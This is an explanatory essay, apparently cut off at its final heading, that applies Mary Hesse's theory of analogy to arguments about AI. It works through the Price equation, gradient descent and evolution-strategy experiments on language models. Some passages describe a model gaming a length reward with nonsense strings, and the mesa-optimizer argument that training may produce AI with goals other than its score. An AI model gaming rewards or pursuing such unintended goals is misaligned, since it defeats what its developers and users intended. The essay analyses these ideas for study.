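# Evolution, corporations and human learning as analogies for AI: a classification by Mary Hesse's categories

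## What did Hesse mean by material, formal, positive, negative and neutral analogy?

In an argument from analogy, someone reasons from a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, to a less familiar one, the target. Such arguments are common in writing about artificial intelligence because much of the debate concerns superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person and which nobody has yet been able to study. Writers therefore reason from natural selection, corporations or the way people learn.

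In the evolution analogy, natural selection favoured traits that left more offspring, yet the humans it produced want food, sex and company, and often use contraception. Its proponents infer that training an AI to achieve a high score can likewise produce a system that wants something other than the score. The source of the corporation analogy is organisations that can do more than any one person and that pursue ends, above all profit, which their staff and customers may not share. Some writers use it to warn about superintelligent AI, others to argue that societies already know how to live with powerful agents that are not human. The source of the human-learning analogy is a brain that learns from error and reward and, over some years, acquires values such as honesty or loyalty to friends. Its proponents infer that a trained system will acquire its values in a similar way.

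All three require some account of what training is. A present-day AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program compares the model's output with the output its developers want and computes a single number for the error, called the loss. Gradient descent then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss, and the process repeats. For example, a model with one parameter, w, might predict 2w where the right answer is 6, with the squared error, (2w − 6)², as its loss. At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so the loss falls as w rises. A step of one tenth the size of the slope raises w to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64, and the next step raises it to 2.92. A large language model is trained the same way with billions of parameters, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the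 word that comes next in a text.

Reward, by contrast, is a number that training pushes up. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both numbers are usually proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developers want. For example, software can pass all its tests and still not do its job.

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963; page numbers below refer to the 1966 edition), the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations run across a row and can be identity, difference or similarity. Vertical relations run down a column and link properties within the source or within the target. Hesse expected most vertical relations to be causal (p. 59, quoted in John Norton's *The Material Theory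 of Induction*). She took her terms for the parts of the comparison from the economist John Maynard Keynes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets them out. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of whatever is true of the source but still unsettled for the target, and the conclusion of an analogical argument always comes from it.

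### Sound and light

One of Hesse's main examples compares sound with light. A physicist around 1850 could have drawn up the table like this:

| Sound (source) ↕ vertical | ↔ horizontal | Light (target) ↕ vertical | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| echoes | alike | reflections | positive |
| loudness | alike | brightness | positive |
| pitch | alike | colour | positive |
| about 340 metres a second in air | unlike | about 300,000 kilometres a second | negative |
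| needs a medium to travel in | unknown | needs a medium? | neutral |

The vertical relations are those of wave motion. A sound wave that strikes a cliff comes back as an echo; larger vibrations make the sound louder, and faster ones raise its pitch. Light waves likewise come back from a mirror; larger oscillations make the light brighter, and faster ones shift its colour towards the blue.

The argument concerned the last row. Sound is a wave and needs a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light, also a wave, needs one too, and they called it the ether. Norton counts this among the failures of analogical reasoning, since the ether fared poorly after Einstein introduced relativity theory. The row has moved from neutral to negative because the vertical relations differ. A sound wave consists of moving air and cannot exist without it, whereas a light wave consists of changing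 electric and magnetic fields, which cross empty space. Nobody in 1850 could have learned this from the table. The labels positive, negative and neutral depend on what people know at a given date, and an argument that was sensible given that knowledge can still turn out wrong.

Hesse called an analogy like this one material. According to *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), she required that people be able to recognise the likeness before and independently of the argument, given the language and common assumptions of their community. On this reading, the two sides need not share a physical property, though the word "material" suggests that they must. Hesse called such likenesses "pre-theoretic". Echoes and reflections qualify because people noticed the resemblance long before they had a detailed theory of either.

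Loudness and brightness probably qualify too. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008) reports an exercise in which people matched words about sound with words about light. Agreement was 100% for "echoes" with "reflects" and 90.9% for "loud" with "bright". But the exercise supplied both lists of words, so the figures show only how natural the pairs look once somebody has proposed the analogy, which is weaker than what Hesse wanted. Pitch and colour are more doubtful. Hesse offered them as a material likeness, but Norton points out that using the likeness requires numerical measures of both, which depend on a wave theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same pair as an example of formal similarity.

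### The same equation, and a bare assertion

Two domains are formally analogous, on page 68 of Hesse's book, if both are "interpretations of the same formal theory". A wire and a pipe will serve as an example. Ohm's law relates the voltage difference Δv between the ends of a wire to the current i and the wire's resistance R. Poiseuille's law relates the pressure difference Δp between the ends of a pipe to the volume of fluid V̇ that passes each second and a constant k for the pipe:

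Δv = iR

Δp = V̇k

Swapping the symbols turns one law into the other. Voltage and pressure correspond because they occupy the same place in the two laws, and a person could not notice any likeness between them without the equations.

Anything that follows from the shared equation alone is true of both wires and pipes. When two wires are joined end to end, the same current runs through both, and the total voltage difference is i(R₁ + R₂). Likewise, the total pressure difference across two pipes joined end to end is V̇(k₁ + k₂). But the shared equation doesn't determine the constants R and k, which depend on radius differently. Halving the radius of a round wire multiplies its resistance by four, while halving the radius of a pipe multiplies k by sixteen. An engineer who used the factor of four for pipes would order far too small a pump.

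Hesse considered formal analogies weak evidence. Her example was an elliptical membrane and an acrobat keeping balance, which both obey an equation named after the mathematician Émile Mathieu. On page 69 she calls the analogy "useless for prediction", because the corresponding terms are not similar. That is too strong, because engineers have long predicted the stresses in a planned structure from measurements on flowing water, using the fact that equations of the same form govern both. But they could do this only because they already knew that the equations held for the structure, which they could not have learned from a formal analogy.

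*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) makes the same point with gravity and electric force. Both weaken with the square of the distance. From outside, a round planet attracts as if all its mass were at its centre, and by the same mathematics a round distribution of charge acts like a single charge at its centre. But the two laws are logically independent, and the law for charges rests on its own measurements, so the analogy gives "an expectation, not a constraint".

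Formal likeness is also easy to find. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same.

In Hesse's comparison of father and child with state and citizen, the two sides do not share even an equation. A father resembles a state, and a child a citizen, only once somebody asserts that the state protects the citizen and is owed obedience, as a father protects a child and is owed obedience. Since the likeness comes only from the asserted relation, it cannot be evidence for that relation. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, cite page 63, where Hesse treats persuasion as the purpose of such a comparison. On her account, the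 speaker draws moral consequences from relations the audience already knows and hopes the audience will adopt the picture.

Ratti and Zuchowski add that, besides persuading and predicting, an analogy can suggest a research strategy. In the 1950s the physicist George Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem, with an alphabet of four letters on one side and twenty on the other. This comparison was useful to biologists as a research strategy without having to predict any property of DNA. Ratti and Zuchowski see the same use in a comparison between machine learning and drug development. Doctors often use drugs without understanding how they work, based on associations with little theory behind them, and rely on randomised trials to manage the risk. Machine learning is in a similar position. The comparison suggests that methods of that kind are worth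 adapting, but it doesn't establish that a trial would show an AI model to be reliable.

### Hesse's three requirements

Hesse set three requirements for an argument that aims to predict. First, the horizontal relations must include some pre-theoretic likenesses (page 68). Second, the vertical relations in the source must be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense", with no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind may operate in the target (page 87). Third, nobody can have shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties and causal relations (page 91). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, calls these requirements a fair approximation of ordinary norms. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls each one too strict, and Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad.

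Hesse's simplest table compares the earth with the moon. Both are spherical, but only the earth has an atmosphere, and the open question is whether the moon has people. The difference matters more than the likeness because people need an atmosphere but do not need to live on a sphere. Counting likenesses and differences would not settle the question, since there is one of each. On pages 58 and 59, in a passage Pietsch quotes at length in *A causal approach to analogy*, Hesse gives the general rule that the argument is strong if the shared properties causally favour the conclusion, and weak or invalid if the differences tend to prevent it.

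Pietsch starts from a similar rule, that a predictive analogy holds when the two sides differ only in causally irrelevant respects, and then lists cases that do not fit. A burning match makes no difference in a room with nothing to burn, and two relevant differences may cancel each other out. So irrelevance always depends on the circumstances, and judging it takes some knowledge of the target.

Physicists had great success modelling the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Then they discovered that heat is not conserved, since work can turn into heat and heat into work. Because conservation was so central to the theory of fluid flow, the analogy was no longer acceptable under Hesse's third requirement.

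### Galton's machine

The philosopher Francesco Nappo has proposed a third class, non-causal analogy, for arguments that fit neither of Hesse's two classes. Like material analogies, these start from similarities that people can recognise beforehand, but the links within each column hold by mathematical or other necessity.

Nappo's most instructive case is an argument that the scientist Francis Galton published in 1877. Data collected by the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet showed that a heritable trait, such as height, often has almost the same average and spread from one generation to the next. This was puzzling because children vary around their parents, and new variation in every generation should widen the spread.

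Galton's answer was a shot-dropping machine, the quincunx. Pellets start in a bell-shaped heap. They run down sloping chutes that move each pellet towards the middle in proportion to its distance from it, making the heap narrower and taller. Then they fall through rows of spikes that knock them left or right with equal chance and spread them out again. The final heap has the same average and spread as the first. Galton concluded that heredity, too, must contain a pull towards the average, which he called reversion.

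A short calculation shows what holds the spread steady. Let V be the variance of the top heap (the average squared distance from its middle), r the fraction of that distance that a pellet keeps after the chutes, and s² the variance that the spikes add. The bottom heap then has the variance

V′ = r²V + s²

and this equals V when V = s²/(1 − r²). With r = ½ and s² = 3 the steady value is 4: the chutes reduce 4 to 1, and the spikes restore it to 4. If the pellets go through the machine again and again, a heap that starts too wide, at 16, shrinks to 7, then to 4.75, and closes in on 4. Take away the chutes, and the variance grows by 3 on every run.

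Gravity and the angle of the chutes affect the machine's behaviour only by setting r and s². Any process with the same r and s² must behave in the same way, so the lack of chutes in heredity does little to weaken Galton's argument. A critic would have to challenge its premises, for instance by showing that the pull in real populations is not proportional to distance, or that some other process keeps the spread constant. An inference from mice to people is easier to undermine. If a drug cures mice through their immune system, one newly discovered difference between the mouse and human immune systems can remove the reason to expect that it will cure patients.

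The argument is not a formal analogy in Hesse's sense either. Anyone who plots the heights of two generations can see the two matching bell curves, both there and in the machine, before learning about reversion. The wire and the pipe had no such visible similarity.

Some analogies, such as those in mathematics, involve no causes. Every polygon has as many corners as edges. Cangiotti and Nappo (2022), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice*, consider the guess, by simple proportion, that every solid has as many edges as faces. The guess is wrong, since a cube has twelve edges and six faces. A better argument imagines a few solids squashed flat and divided into triangles, which leads to the correct rule that corners plus faces equal edges plus two. The same procedure looks possible for any convex solid, which is a reason to expect the rule to hold generally. On their account, a mathematical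 analogy lends real support only if it rests on likenesses recognisable beforehand and carries over some robust mathematical connection, which takes the place of Hesse's causes.

### A test in five steps

Together, these distinctions provide a working test for analogies. The test applies to one conclusion at a time, because comparing the same two cases, such as the wire and the pipe, can support one conclusion and mislead about another.

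1. State the conclusion that the argument transfers from source to target.
2. List the paired properties, and mark each pair as positive, negative or neutral on present knowledge.
3. Ask whether a person could recognise each likeness without the analogy.
4. Ask what links the properties to the conclusion on each side: a cause, a mathematical or other necessity, a shared equation, or only somebody's assertion.
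5. Ask whether a known difference breaks that link.

The verdict is causal when the likenesses are recognisable and causes of the same kind lead to the conclusion on both sides, as with a drug that works in mice and in patients. It is non-causal when the likenesses are recognisable but the link is a necessity, as with Galton's pellets. It is purely formal when the conclusion rests only on a shared equation, as with the total pressure difference across two pipes. Such a conclusion is only as good as the separate evidence that the equation holds for the target. The verdict is neither for all other conclusions, including the citizen's duty of obedience and any conclusion that fails at the fifth step, as the ether now does.

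Often nobody knows what the link in the target is. Hesse's wording on page 87 allows for this. She required only that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the target, not proof that it does. Such an argument can therefore count as causal provisionally, with the link itself listed under the neutral analogy.

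## What mathematics do natural selection and gradient descent share?

Natural selection changes a whole population and gradient descent changes a single model, but the same equation can describe one step of either. The evolution analogy is therefore at least formal in Hesse's sense. The equation assumes very little about the two processes, and how much the analogy can support depends on those assumptions.

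### The Price equation

The American population geneticist George Price published the equation in 1970. Suppose a population of finches contains several types that differ in beak length. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has the trait value θᵢ. One generation later its share is qᵢ′, and its descendants have the trait value θᵢ′. Its relative fitness, wᵢ, is the ratio qᵢ′/qᵢ, so a type with fitness 1.2 has increased its share by a fifth. (From here on, w means fitness, not a model's parameter.) Average fitness is 1 because the shares add up to 1 in both generations.

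The average beak length changes by

Δθ̄ = Σqᵢ′θᵢ′ − Σqᵢθᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′θᵢ splits this into two sums:

Δθ̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σqᵢ′(θᵢ′ − θᵢ)

In the first sum the shares change while the trait values stay fixed. Since qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ, it equals Σqᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ, which is the covariance of fitness and trait. The second sum is the average difference between descendants and ancestors, with more weight on the types that left more descendants. This gives the Price equation:

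Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

For example, if two equally common types have trait values 1 and 2 and fitness 0.8 and 1.2, their shares go from 0.5 each to 0.4 and 0.6. The average trait rises by 0.1, from 1.5 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. Multiplying the variance of the trait by the slope of fitness against the trait gives the same increase. Each type is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is 0.25, and fitness rises by 0.4 for each unit of the trait, which gives 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

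In the gradient case, a model has one parameter, currently at 1.5, and its performance score rises with slope 0.4 at that point. A gradient step adds the slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.25, the step adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the parameter also ends at 1.6.

The match does not last. If the two types' fitness ratio stays the same, the population's average goes to 1.69, then 1.77, and approaches 2 in ever smaller steps. It can never pass 2, because selection on its own only changes the shares of types that already exist. As one type takes over, the variance shrinks towards zero, and so does the population's "learning rate". The model has no such limit, and with the same slope and learning rate it goes to 1.7, then 1.8, and passes 2 on the sixth step.

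So far, descendants have had the same trait values as their ancestors. If the second type's descendants have a trait value of 1.9 instead of 2, the second term of the equation is 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06. The average then rises by only 0.04, to 1.54.

### Frank's rewriting

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrote the equation in a form that also covers the algorithms people use to train AI models:

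Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

He starts by fitting a straight line to fitness plotted against the trait. If the line has slope f, then Cov(w, θ) is the trait's variance times f, as in the two-type example. With several traits, f becomes a list of slopes, one for each trait with the others held constant, and the variance becomes a matrix M of variances and covariances.

The matrix matters when traits vary together. Suppose that beak length and body size each have a variance of 0.25, that their covariance is 0.1, and that survival rises with beak length, with slope 0.4, but does not depend on body size. Beak length then rises by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and body size also rises, by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

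Frank calls f the force and M the metric, because M sets how far a given force moves each trait. The bias, b, is the Price equation's second term, E(wΔθ), and covers changes in the trait values themselves. He separately adds the last term, ξ, which is noise that averages zero.

Frank gets from a population to a single model by narrowing the population around its average. As he does so, the fitted slope becomes an ordinary gradient, but the variance goes to zero, so something else has to replace it in the matrix M. Frank allows any matrix that rescales steps in a sensible way, arguing that the size of an update depends only on the values of the terms and not on how they arose. This is mathematically correct, but it means that a learning rate of 0.25, for example, need not be the variance of anything.

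| Process | M | f | b | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | variances and covariances of the traits | slope of fitness on each trait | differences between descendants and ancestors | chance in survival and reproduction |
| Gradient descent | learning rate | downhill slope of the loss | none | none |
| Stochastic gradient descent | learning rate | downhill slope of the loss | none | error from using a small batch of examples |
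| Newton's method | inverse of the loss's curvature | downhill slope of the loss | none | none |
| Adam | a separate learning rate for each parameter | downhill slope of the loss | memory of earlier slopes | error from using a small batch of examples |

In the one-parameter example from the previous section, with the loss now written (2x − 6)², gradient descent with M = 0.1 moved x from 1 to 2.6. Newton's method divides the slope of 16 by the curvature of 8 and reaches the minimum at 3 in one step.

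Adam, a very common optimizer for training large models, keeps a running average of recent slopes for each parameter and another of their squares. The step is the learning rate times the average slope, divided by the square root of the average square. With the usual settings, the average slope is one tenth the newest slope and nine tenths the previous average. The newest slope therefore supplies f, the older ones supply b, and the learning rate and the division make up M. In Frank's account, Adam uses information from the points it has visited over time, whereas selection uses a population spread out at one moment.

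The fit can be loose, as the bias term shows. The same letter stands for the momentum that the Adam optimizer computes from earlier gradients and for the difference between a finch and its parents. These quantities have nothing in common except their place in the equation.

### Mutation and selection on a network's weights

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that, under certain conditions, a process that only mutates and selects will follow a gradient without ever computing it. Frank's law does not settle this question. Their procedure adds a small random number to each weight of a single neural network and compares the loss before and after. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes selection stricter.

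A network with one parameter is enough to see why this works. Let the loss rise to the right with slope g, and let each mutation move the parameter a small distance ε to the left or right with equal chance. The program always keeps a move to the left. It keeps a move to the right with probability e^(−βgε), which is close to 1 − βgε when ε is small. The average move is therefore

½(−ε) + ½ε(1 − βgε) = −½βε²g

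This is a gradient descent step with learning rate ½βε². Harmful mutations survive slightly less often than helpful ones, by an amount that depends on the slope.

The full proof covers any number of weights and any network design. If the mutations have variance σ², then in the limit of small mutations the weights follow gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise. When β is infinite, the program keeps only harmless mutations. The average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. In the one-parameter case, for example, the program keeps every move to the left and none to the right, so the average step is −½ε however steep the slope is.

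Whitelam and colleagues then tried mutations of finite size. They trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave and kept only mutations that did not raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, while the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. For a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs produced almost the same network as gradient descent. In another test, with β at 1,000, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, though their average still roughly followed it. With larger mutations, the network could still learn, but along a different path from gradient descent. Beyond some mutation size, it could not learn in any reasonable time.

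Gradient descent thus agrees with an average over many runs, whereas life on Earth has had only one run. The procedure also works on one network at a time. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as populations of networks that exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### From networks to organisms

One defender of the comparison has tried to bring the result closer to biology with three models of selection. In the simplest, a genome is a list of continuous numbers, and a parent leaves one perfect copy and one mutant. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the fitter of the pair is more likely to survive. The average surviving mutation points up the fitness gradient, for much the same reason as in Whitelam's procedure. A variant replaces the pair with two groups of organisms and assumes mutations are rare, so that each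 one spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next appears. The most realistic version lets many mutations spread at once. Mating eventually combines the successful ones in a single genome, and their sum is again, on average, a step up the gradient.

All three models assume that a genome's fitness never changes. In nature, fitness often depends on other organisms. For example, a rare colour may protect a moth only until most moths have it. The most realistic model also assumes that the population never splits into separate species. If mutations are more likely in some directions than in others, the average step will be biased towards those directions.

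A critic of these models denied that they show an equivalence, mainly because of how they treat noise. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from which examples happen to be in a batch, and one example can affect many parameters in a fixed proportion. If each batch pushes two parameters by either (0.1, 0.2) or (−0.1, −0.2), the two always rise or fall together. In the models of selection, mutations are equally likely in every direction, so a step of (0.1, −0.2) is as common as one of (0.1, 0.2). The models therefore leave out correlations that are part of how training changes a network.

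The defender replied that a fuller model could include these correlations. Organisms meet a varying sample of environments, which could correspond to the training batch, and geneticists find that traits change together. This is plausible, and the covariances in Frank's M allow for it. But the fact that a model could contain the right correlations does not show that evolution and training have the same ones. The defender conceded that the proof had not shown that the noise in the two processes matches.

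They also disagreed about step size. The learning rate in plain gradient descent does not depend on the size of the gradient, but the multiplier in the models of selection does. The defender considered this a minor detail because Adam and other standard methods also adjust their steps. The critic answered that people keep inventing such methods because the differences matter. Adam, the critic said, is often much faster than plain stochastic gradient descent, and the two tend to find solutions with different characteristics.

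The critic's most general objection was that the gradient was bound to appear in the result. If mutations are small enough and favour no direction, only the slope of the fitness function distinguishes one direction from another, so any average direction the calculation produces must depend on that slope. By this standard, nearly every method that improves a system by small local changes would count as equivalent to gradient descent. At finite step sizes, natural selection also differs from gradient descent because trying out a mutation reveals something about the curvature of the landscape, which an ordinary gradient step ignores.

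The critic is right that "equivalent" is too strong, but selection under these assumptions does belong to a broad family of noisy methods that climb a gradient on average. The defender accepted roughly this narrower claim, and added that more specific evidence about AI systems would usually override predictions from natural selection.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Experiments on large language models now provide some of that evidence. An evolution strategy is an algorithm that borrows mutation and selection to train a model without computing gradients. Engineers had long assumed that it could not cope with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune all the parameters of models with between 0.5 and 8 billion of them. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of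 text.)

In each round, their program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise εₙ to each. It scores every copy on the task and converts the scores to Zₙ, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Then it updates the original parameters:

θ → θ + α · (1/30) · ΣZₙεₙ

Since the Zₙ average zero, the sum divided by 30 is the covariance of score and noise. The update is therefore the selection term of the Price equation, multiplied by a constant. With the settings in these experiments, a copy that scores one standard deviation above average in effect has a fitness of 1.5. Unlike any organism, a copy that scores more than two standard deviations below average would have negative fitness. The program also differs from biology in that it discards all 30 copies after each round and makes new ones around the updated average, so the variance never runs out, unlike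 in the two-type example.

Qiu and colleagues compared this evolution strategy with two gradient-based methods of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and gradient steps make the better ones more likely. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. It usually reached the same accuracy with less than a fifth as many training examples.

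Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not find this advantage. They tested two models on four tasks, and GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by about four points or less. Two of the models and tasks overlap with the earlier work:

| Countdown accuracy (%) | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
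|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

For the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about equally well in both experiments, while GRPO did far better in the later one. The original gap may therefore be due more to how well each team had set up GRPO than to evolution. Later results are also mixed. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which used a newer model with 4 billion parameters, the evolution strategy came out slightly ahead on all four tasks when it ran for 300 rounds.

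GRPO and the evolution strategy can perform similarly on the task they train for, but they differ more in their other effects on the model. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with each method and tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning that was not part of the training. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO, but with the evolution strategy it kept falling even after progress on Countdown had stopped, by about 10% from its best value. The evolution strategy also moved the weights roughly a thousand times further from their starting point than GRPO did.

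Hoy and colleagues found a smaller but still very large ratio, between 87 and 107, and an explanation for it. Most directions in which the weights can move make almost no difference to the task. GRPO hardly moves along them. The evolution strategy adds random noise along every direction in every round, and selection does nothing to remove it where it has no effect on the score. The result is a random walk, and the expected squared distance from the start is

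α²Td/N

for T rounds, d parameters and N copies. With α = 0.00075, 100 rounds, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, the distance comes to about 86.6. They measured 87.3. In Frank's terms, Mf does the useful work and ξ accounts for nearly all the movement. This is similar to genetic drift, in which traits that make no difference to survival change by chance. Hoy and colleagues mention that other researchers have reported such random walks in the evolution of influenza, but also in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, so drift does not neatly separate evolution from training.

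Whether the drift causes forgetting is unsettled, though a model can evidently drift far and forget little. Hoy's team trained a model on four tasks in turn, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose by 2.2 with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found weight changes 41 to 44 times as large as GRPO's, yet performance on other tasks mostly held up. They could undo most of the individual weight changes, starting with the smallest, and keep most of the improvement. They think the earlier result reflects overfitting to a small training set, and it came from only one model, one training task and one test.

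Ba and colleagues also gave the models several attempts at each question. On average, GRPO improved the first attempt more, while the evolution strategy did better when one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts was enough. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on the first attempt rose from 44.1% to 47.1% with GRPO and to 45.9% with the evolution strategy. With 32 attempts, average accuracy fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO but rose to 80.4% with the evolution strategy. GRPO made the model's best answers more frequent and rarer correct answers less frequent. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the same narrowing under reinforcement learning and suggests that evolution strategies preserve a wider range of solutions.

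GRPO and the evolution strategy also differed in how they responded to a proxy reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers by comparing each answer's length with that of the shortest correct one, without checking the answer's content. Under GRPO, the model sometimes produced strings of nonsense symbols of about the right length, unless a large enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. This did not happen under the evolution strategy, even without a penalty. They ran each setting only four times, on one model, so this is thin evidence that evolution strategies generally resist gaming a reward.

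There is still reason to expect some difference, because an evolution strategy raises the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model. A narrow peak that most of the copies miss can therefore count for less than a lower but broader plateau. On a simple enough landscape, averaging doesn't change the direction of the update. If noise of variance σ² shifts x in the loss (2x − 6)², the average loss is (2x − 6)² + 4σ², which is higher everywhere but has the same slope. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves a similar result for EGGROLL, a more efficient method from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that restricts each mutation to a simple pattern. EGGROLL's average update recovers the gradient exactly whenever the objective is quadratic, however large the mutations are. The small-mutation limit is needed only where the landscape is more irregular, which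 is also where narrow ways of gaming a reward would be found.

It is still surprising that 30 copies are enough for billions of parameters, since earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. *Neural Thickets* (2026) points to a possible reason. In a model already trained on a great deal of text, a few directions may account for most of the possible improvement on a task, and many random mutations would then have some component along them. If so, the result depends on the earlier training, which used gradient descent, and provides little evidence about whether mutation and selection could have produced such a model from scratch.

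### Which conclusions carry over

Frank writes that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis", and the derivation supports this. Fitness is by definition the ratio of the new share to the old, so the Price equation is true of any change in an average, whatever caused it. If waves carry the lighter pebbles off a beach, the average weight of the remaining pebbles rises by exactly Cov(w, θ). Frank's law also covers Bayesian updating, in which a person revises the probabilities of hypotheses after seeing new data. Hypotheses take the place of types, and how well each predicted the data takes the place of fitness. Hesse thought formal matches were easy to find, and almost anything would fit this one.

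Some conclusions do follow from the form alone. In the two-type example, the new shares raise average fitness, measured on the old scale, from 1 to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.04. In general, the gain is f times Mf, here 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and it cannot be negative for any M that qualifies as a metric. The matching gradient step has the same predicted gain. This conclusion is purely formal by the test in the previous section, and it requires separate evidence in each case that its conditions hold. They can fail for gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.3, one step from x = 1 overshoots the minimum and raises the loss (2x − 6)² from 16 to 31.4.

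The result of Whitelam and colleagues supports somewhat more. Even without the mathematics, one can see that selection and training both build up small changes that happened to work. If mutations are small and the measure of success is fixed, the average path must then lead down the gradient, much as the steady spread had to occur in Galton's machine. That both processes tend to follow a local slope without foresight is therefore a reasonable candidate for a non-causal analogy. Its weak point is the premise of a fixed measure of success, since fitness in nature changes with the environment and with the population itself.

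The conclusion that matters most in the AI debate is that a trained system may come to want something other than its score. This can't be derived from any version of the equation, because θ can stand for a beak length or a parameter, but no term stands for what a finch or a model wants. An argument for that conclusion has to show how selection and training produce goals, and whether they do so through the same kind of cause.

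Experiments on language models add a reason for caution even where the mathematics fits well. Evolution strategies and GRPO can start from the same model, optimize the same reward and reach similar scores, yet produce models that differ in how much they forget and how varied their answers are. Both methods fit Frank's law, but with different values of M and ξ. Applying a conclusion about such side effects from evolution to training would require knowing that M and ξ are alike in the relevant respects in both. We have no general reason to expect this, since natural processes determine M in a population, while an engineer chooses it in training.

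## Does natural selection produce desires by the same kind of cause as training produces goals?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known technical form of the argument from evolution to the goals of AI. It distinguishes what a system does well from what it aims at. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. A route planner compares routes by a measure stored in its program, such as travel time, and picks the best one. Training might produce a neural network that works like the route planner, and its measure need not be the training score. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and a network of this kind a mesa-optimizer.

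Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with natural selection as the base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers. To a first approximation, selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning that they and their relatives leave many copies of their genes. Plants do this with fixed responses. People also make plans and choose between them according to what they want, which is rarely to leave more copies of their genes. They can therefore do things without precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

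Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely much more on the analogy in the fourth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells their main example, in which prehistoric people with a drive to find energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories as such, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Sex and contraception follow the same pattern, and Yudkowsky had already used condoms as an example in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers will almost certainly fail to give an AI drives that stay compatible with human well-being outside training. They expect the drives it does acquire to be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail.

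The examples could support a weak conclusion, that selecting for X need not produce something that wants X, or a strong one, that an AI's goals will be unpredictable and far from the ones its developers intended. Even harsh critics of the analogy tend to accept the weak conclusion, and most of the dispute is about the inference from it to the strong one.

### Do people really not want fitness?

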